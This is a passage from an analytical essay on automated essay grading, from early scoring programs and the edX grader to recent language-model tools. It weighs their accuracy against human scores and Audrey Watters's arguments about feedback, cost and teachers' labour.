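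A teacher grading with a general-purpose language model gives it the rubric and the essay and asks for a score, usually without any graded examples. In an early test described by The Hechinger Report, researchers told ChatGPT to pretend to be a teacher and score 1,800 essays that trained raters had already marked. Older scoring programs had been more accurate, but each had needed hundreds of graded essays first. Models have improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence about the best ones now. Schools have already adopted the method for its convenience. Axios' *Teachers are embracing ChatGPT-powered grading* (2024) reported that Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, whose materials are in 90% of American schools, had bought Writable, a grading tool that uses ChatGPT.

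In *Popular AI essay graders often disagree with humans, and each other*, the journalist Todd Feathers describes testing Writable and Grammarly on 100 student essays that experts had scored from 1 to 6. Grammarly gave 25 out of 100 to one essay and 73 to another, though the experts had scored both a 2. Writable reversed the order, giving the first 12.06 out of 18 and the second 6.96.

On average, the tools' scores rose with the experts' scores. The exception was that Grammarly gave lower marks to essays the experts had scored 3 than to those they had scored 2. Both tools' scores varied widely among essays the experts had scored the same. The experts' average score for students still learning English was 29% below their average for other students. The gap was 28% with Grammarly and 14% with Writable, but only 26 of the essays came from English learners. Feathers used the free versions and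 could not enter the essay question in Grammarly, so the test was a little unfair to Grammarly. The test is good evidence that a single score from such a tool can be badly wrong, and weaker evidence about bias.

Vendors describe machine grading more favorably. In November 2026, CoGrader announced that its tool came within one point of the official Texas score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers, according to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026). The top score for a Texas essay is 5. A program that gave every essay a 2 would come within one point on every essay officially scored 1, 2 or 3.

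BABEL is probably out of date as a test of these tools, since a model that can write a coherent essay should recognise one that makes no sense. Students may also find it harder to work out what such a grader rewards, especially if two of them disagree as much as Grammarly and Writable did. Watters's point about audience holds up better because it doesn't depend on the software being crude. Sarah Walker, who teaches tenth-grade English in Austin, went back to pencil and paper to keep her students from using ChatGPT. She also tells them that a machine will score their state exam essays. She believes she once had AI mark a practice essay for that reason, telling the Austin Chronicle that "this is who's going to be your evaluator."

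## What grading by machine does to teaching

Watters's third criticism is about teachers. In "Tossing Sabots" she accepted that software could produce a grade close to a human scorer's, but wrote that a person "can offer so much more than just a grade." In a passage that Reich quotes, she asked "what's the point?" without "substantive, smart, caring, thoughtful, difficult feedback."

A state exam doesn't need to give feedback, since its purpose is to measure students. But a classroom teacher reads an essay largely to find out what the student should work on next, and a score of 4 out of 6 alone doesn't help with that.

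### Cost, class size and "content delivery"

If a grade alone is worth so little to a student, the demand for grading software must come from someone else. In her review of 2012 for Inside Higher Ed, Watters asked why anyone would automate essay grading and answered, "for the sake of efficiency, of course." She then cited the economist William Baumol's theory of "cost disease," which gives the efficiency argument a respectable basis. Factories produce more per worker every year, so they can pay higher wages. A teacher takes as long to read an essay as in 1980, but colleges have to pay today's salaries to keep their teachers, so each essay costs more to grade. Watters quoted a New Yorker article that put the average American college at 16 students per teacher, about the same as 30 years earlier. She didn't dispute the theory but asked what schools would give up to escape the problem it describes.

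In her 2014 Berkeley talk, posted on Hack Education, Watters said that robots "remain non-unionized" and don't ask for a living wage or health care. If teachers no longer have to read what students write, she argued, they can have "massively more" students. She thought colleges could accept this because many people already saw teaching as "content delivery", which a machine can do, rather than as inquiry or a relationship.

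Watters named no college that had enlarged a writing class because of grading software. Her one example of a course without professors was in mathematics at Virginia Tech, where about 8,000 students worked at computers with help from tutors. Classes were often large before grading software was introduced. In Coursera's literature course, thousands of students graded one another, and Reich met history teachers in Tennessee who routinely taught five or six classes of 35 to 40 students.

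Her claim is more convincing if it is only that cheap grading takes away one of the best arguments for small classes. *AI is Manna for Writing Studies*, an article about college writing courses after ChatGPT, describes administrators and colleagues from other departments asking in committee meetings, "do you really need small classes, now that AI can give feedback?" This is evidence of pressure to enlarge classes, but it doesn't show how many have grown.

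Reich had a different answer about who would benefit from the savings. His post on policy compared two American history questions. One asked which colony required every community of 50 families to provide a teacher of reading and writing. The other asked students to choose a date when the United States began to emerge as a world power and defend their choice in two paragraphs. He argued that nearly everyone prefers the second and that schools ask the first mainly because it costs less to score. Cheaper scoring could therefore pay for better questions. But he admitted that states might instead "take every penny saved and spend it on the rising cost of healthcare". So Reich, though sympathetic to the technology, agreed with Watters that the software doesn't determine where the savings go. He also disclosed that Hewlett money had indirectly paid his salary for four years.

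### The machines behind the argument

Watters sees essay graders as the latest in a long line of teaching machines. Her Berkeley talk goes back to an 1866 patent for a device to teach spelling, but it focuses on two psychologists, Sidney Pressey and B. F. Skinner.

Pressey showed his machine at the American Psychological Association's meeting in 1925. A window displayed a multiple-choice question, and the student pressed one of four keys. The next question appeared only after the right answer, and the machine recorded every attempt. Watters opens *The Automatic Teacher* with a 1926 article in which Pressey complained about "the burden of scoring" and saw an insistent need for "labor-saving devices". The article is good evidence for her view that people wanted to save labour from the start. But each of Pressey's questions had one right answer, so his machine could spare teachers some drudgery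 without any judgment of quality.

Skinner developed his own machine in the mid-1950s. He disliked multiple choice, so students entered their answers with levers, and a light came on when they were right. Watters quotes his remark that "as a mere reinforcing mechanism, the teacher is out of date", and then asks whose work is "out-of-date". But Skinner was calling teachers out of date only as a "reinforcing mechanism", meaning that they were badly suited to telling every student at once whether an answer was right. Defenders of essay software usually make a similar argument.

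She also draws on two books about efficiency. Raymond Callahan's *Education and the Cult of Efficiency* (1962) describes how school administrators in the early twentieth century, under pressure to run schools like businesses, applied science to "the financial and mechanical aspects of education." The French philosopher Jacques Ellul feared that education would become "an exercise in conformity." Callahan supports her case better because he describes what administrators did, while Ellul was predicting the future. Even so, the history shows only that the desire for efficiency is old, and a tool built to save money may still teach well.

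Watters treats the origins of the MOOC providers in much the same way. Sebastian Thrun of Udacity had directed Stanford's AI laboratory, Andrew Ng of Coursera directed it after him, and Anant Agarwal left his post as director of MIT's AI laboratory to run what became edX. "That's not a coincidence. That's a trend," she wrote in 2012. Despite this shared background, the providers graded essays differently. Stephen Balfour reported in *Assessing Writing in MOOCs* that edX had chosen software, while Coursera, which was sceptical of it, kept to peer review.

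### The edX grader

In April 2013, edX announced that it would give its essay grader free to any institution that wanted it (Markoff, 2013, *Essay-Grading Software Offers Professors a Break*, New York Times). A teacher would grade 100 answers to a question, and the program would learn from them and grade the rest almost instantly.

Agarwal defended grading software more for its benefits to learning than for its savings. Students often wait days or weeks for a grade, he said, whereas the software would let them rewrite an answer and resubmit it immediately. "There is a huge value in learning with instant feedback," he told the Times. He also said the program's grades differed from an instructor's about as much as two instructors' grades differ from each other.

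The instant feedback was mostly a score. According to Paruchuri, who wrote the program, students saw how many points they had earned on each part of the teacher's rubric. Written comments came only from other students, if the teacher had switched on peer grading. The program also estimated the certainty of each score and showed teachers the least certain ones first, so that they could correct the grades and improve later predictions. This was a sensible use of a teacher's time, but Paruchuri conceded that such software "cannot give detailed feedback like an instructor or peer can", which was Watters's objection.

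Opponents of machine scoring had already started a petition, which Corrigan (2013) publicised in *Petition Against Machine Scoring Essays, HumanReaders.Org* on 25 March, ten days before the Times report. Perelman belonged to the group behind it, Professionals Against Machine Scoring of Student Essays in High-Stakes Assessment. According to the petition, computers can't measure reasoning, good sense, veracity or other essentials of good writing. It had nearly 2,000 signatures when Markoff wrote, including Noam Chomsky's, and more than 3,600 later in April, according to The Conversation's *Computer thinks you're dumb*. The petition opposed machine scoring in high-stakes tests, so a free online course that offered at most a certificate was a borderline case.

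Shermis told Markoff that the critics tended to come from prestigious universities, where students got better feedback than any machine could give, and didn't appreciate "what is actually going on in the real world." The criticism may be fair to Perelman, who spent his career at MIT, but it is less fair to Watters, who had taught composition at a state university.

In *Six Ways the edX Announcement Gets Automated Essay Grading Wrong*, Mayfield (2013) called it "dangerous and irresponsible" to say that 100 graded examples were enough to train a grading program. He asked the educators he worked with for several hundred essays on every question, all graded by trained people. That much work is worthwhile only if hundreds more essays need grading, so he thought the method made no sense in a seminar or a creative writing class. Mayfield was criticising a rival, since he had founded a company to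 develop his own program, LightSIDE. Paruchuri answered that LightSIDE's accuracy would have earned it only 19th place in the Hewlett contest.

*Evaluating the Validity and Applicability of Automated Essay Scoring* (Reilly, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) tested the edX grader in the first two MOOCs to use it, a pharmacy course and a philosophy course from autumn 2013. In each course, the instructor who had graded the training essays later regraded a random sample of the answers the program had scored. The program predicted an overall score for each answer and a score for each part of the rubric. The rubric total in the table is the sum of the scores for those parts.

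| | Pharmacy | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Students enrolled (about) | 15,000 | 29,000 |
| Students who did the assignment (about) | 1,090 | 423 |
| Answers the instructor regraded | 206 | 128 |
| Highest possible score | 8 | 21 |
| Overall score: average gap from instructor | −1.27 | +0.36 |
| Overall score: exact agreement | 17% | 13% |
| Overall score: weighted kappa | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Rubric total: average gap from instructor | −0.24 | +1.02 |
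| Rubric total: exact agreement | 55% | 14% |
| Rubric total: weighted kappa | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The low exact agreement in philosophy is not very damaging, because two careful people would also often give different scores on a 21-point scale. The pharmacy result is worse, because the answers were only five to seven sentences long, yet the program's overall score matched the instructor's only about one time in six and was more than a point too low on average. The rubric total did much better, but edX recorded the overall score as the student's grade.

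These figures neither support nor refute Agarwal's comparison with two instructors, because each course had only one instructor and nobody measured how far a second would have disagreed. The researchers concluded that the tool suited practice better than final grades, and that instructors probably wouldn't want it for high-stakes tests. Users also complained that when they found plagiarised answers, they couldn't give them a zero without distorting what the program learned.

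The philosophy course also had little grading for the machine to take over, since only 423 of its 29,000 students did the assignment. If the instructor had first graded the several hundred answers that Mayfield recommended, few would have been left for the machine. The researchers could study only two courses because so few used the tool that autumn. Speaking at Berkeley the following May, Watters called the AI in MOOCs "incredibly crude" and said their tests were still mostly multiple choice.

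### Comments on first drafts

Some defenders of the software shared Watters's dislike of cheap grading and proposed another use for the software. Reich worked out a plan for a history assignment he had once given to 80 students. He had spent three minutes on each answer, or four hours in all, and each student got a score, a sentence of comment and a few notes in the margin.

Under his plan, Reich would write six standard comments in advance, such as a reminder to support an argument with evidence, and tick the ones that applied to each answer. The software would learn from those ticks. The next year's students would submit a first draft and immediately see the score and comments that similar answers had received. Reich would get a report on the most common problems, teach a short lesson on one of them, and have students revise. Then he would grade all 80 final versions himself, spending three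 minutes on each.

Reich's plan gives students an extra round of feedback and gives him better essays to comment on, but it saves a school nothing, because his own grading would still take four hours. The plan is a good answer to Watters's claim about feedback, since a person still reads the work, but it doesn't answer her claim about cost, because a school could buy the same software and skip the teacher's grading.

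Reich cared more about the teachers in Tennessee. He wrote that spending five minutes per student would take them 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. That is correct for six classes of 40, the top of the range he gave. Five classes of 35 would take about 14 and a half hours, still a great deal for one assignment. He said he was all for more money and smaller classes, but that "in the meantime" such teachers needed help.

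In discussing Reich's plan, Feldstein distinguished teaching better from teaching more cheaply. He borrowed a measure from another education writer, David Wiley, called "standard deviations per dollar", which divides how much students learn by what it costs. Doubling the learning improves the ratio as much as halving the cost. Feldstein complained that the market had rewarded only cost-cutting, and he saw robot grading as a "classic case of a market gone awry." He agreed with Watters on this but differed mainly in thinking that schools could change what they asked vendors for.

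One teacher's 80 essays were too few to train a program, so Feldstein suggested that teachers with similar students and grading habits could pool theirs. Language models have since removed this obstacle.

Mayfield also wanted machines to help with drafts, and pointed out that a program can read any number of them. Laura Gibbs, a teacher who replied to him, doubted that the comments would be any good. Every semester she gave grammar checkers the same test as her students, and the checkers did worse than her worst students. She asked for one real example of useful feedback from a computer. Mayfield wrote that every teacher he spoke to said much the same.

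There was some evidence that students liked machine feedback. In The Hechinger Report, the journalist Annie Murphy Paul gave a reason students at the New Jersey Institute of Technology had revised so much more with e-rater. According to Klobucar, who taught there, they found an instructor's red pen "corrective, even punitive" but didn't feel rebuked by a computer.

Paul also described a study at Alexandria University in Egypt by Khaled El Ebyary and Scott Windeatt. Trainee English teachers who had "virtually never" revised their essays all began to revise and resubmit them once they used Criterion. They also repeated words less, wrote shorter sentences and corrected their grammar and spelling. Such a program can detect most of these changes, so the study is stronger evidence that students acted on the comments than that they had better things to say. The study's design may also explain part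 of the rise in revision, because students received feedback on two drafts for each topic.

Paul advised letting the machine comment but never grade. In reply, the commenter in The New Atlantis, who was very likely Watters, asked whether immediate feedback matters at all for learning to write, and why people call a comment "individualized" when an algorithm produces it. Neither question shows that the machine's comments don't help. The commenter's last question, which is harder to dismiss, was how the "work" of reading differs from the "work" of grading, and whether a school can automate one without the other.

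### Teachers' time since ChatGPT

Teachers who use language models to grade have to decide how much of the reading to do themselves. The Hechinger Report calculated that a high school English teacher with 150 students needs 50 hours to grade one assignment if she spends 20 minutes on each essay. If software drafts the comments and she spends 12 minutes reading each essay and checking the comments, she saves 20 hours. If she spends only two minutes, she saves 45 hours, but mostly because she can hardly be reading the essays.

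Education Week (2025) reports that guides to good practice advise teachers to review whatever the software decides, and it describes one teacher who always does. Teachers in the same article say the tools let them give feedback that they otherwise couldn't manage. About two-thirds of teachers who use AI at work believe it has improved their grading and feedback, according to a figure in *What Students Gain When Teachers, Not AI, Grade Students' Work*. Teachers are well placed to judge whether a tool helps them, but their opinion of their own feedback doesn't show that students write better.

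The American government has paid for development too. IES's *CoGrader 2.0* (2025), a grant record from the US Education Department's research arm, lists $460,190 for a year's work on CoGrader, the grading tool later advertised for its accuracy on Texas essays. The stated aim was more frequent feedback and the problem was the "bottleneck" of grading, which is close to Pressey's complaint of 1926.

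Charles Logan, Philip Nichols and Antero Garcia, three education researchers, doubt that teachers will keep the time that machine grading saves them. In an article that NEPC's *Lessons From Luddites* (2026) summarises, they argue that managing platforms, fixing technical problems and entering data will absorb it. They think teachers will also lose skill, because commenting on essays is one way they get to know their students. Like Watters in 2012, they take workers who broke machines as their model. They point out that the Luddites, nineteenth-century English cloth workers, objected to how owners used the machines rather than to machinery itself. The argument about lost skill is plausible, but it rests mostly on the history of other trades. Nobody in this dispute has measured well how teachers' hours change over a year of AI grading.

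Watters had planned to make her own argument in a book. The commenter in The New Atlantis was writing a chapter on robot graders and labour for a book on teaching machines, and an early description of Watters's *Teaching Machines* raised the question of "whose labor" such devices might replace. In July 2019 Watters wrote that "harsh but fair" feedback had made her rethink the book's content and organisation. The chapter apparently didn't survive, at least as she had planned it. The published book stops before the digital computer, and in his review for Education Next, Michael Horn described it as two "microhistories".

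Watters has returned to labour in her newsletter, Second Breakfast, mostly in writing about AI in education as a whole. *The Broken Record* compares the current promises with the "MOOC revolution" of 2012. In *To Dismantle Democracy, You Subvert Public Schools* (2026), she counts the technology among conservative efforts to weaken public schools. She argues that the industry has long moved curriculum, assessment and "teaching itself" into private hands, "hollowing out the expertise within institutions". "Ed-Tech is Management" (November 2026) opens with the historian David Noble's observation that technical people come to side with managers rather than labour.

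Her case against the software also depends less on its faults than it once did. In 2012 she objected that a robot could give a grade but not feedback, and a language model can now write a page of comments in seconds. In a later newsletter that NEPC reposted, she wrote that whether AI works "does not matter – to me at least", because she considers it unethical and "politically regressive". That objection would still apply if the comments improved or a study showed that students learn from them.
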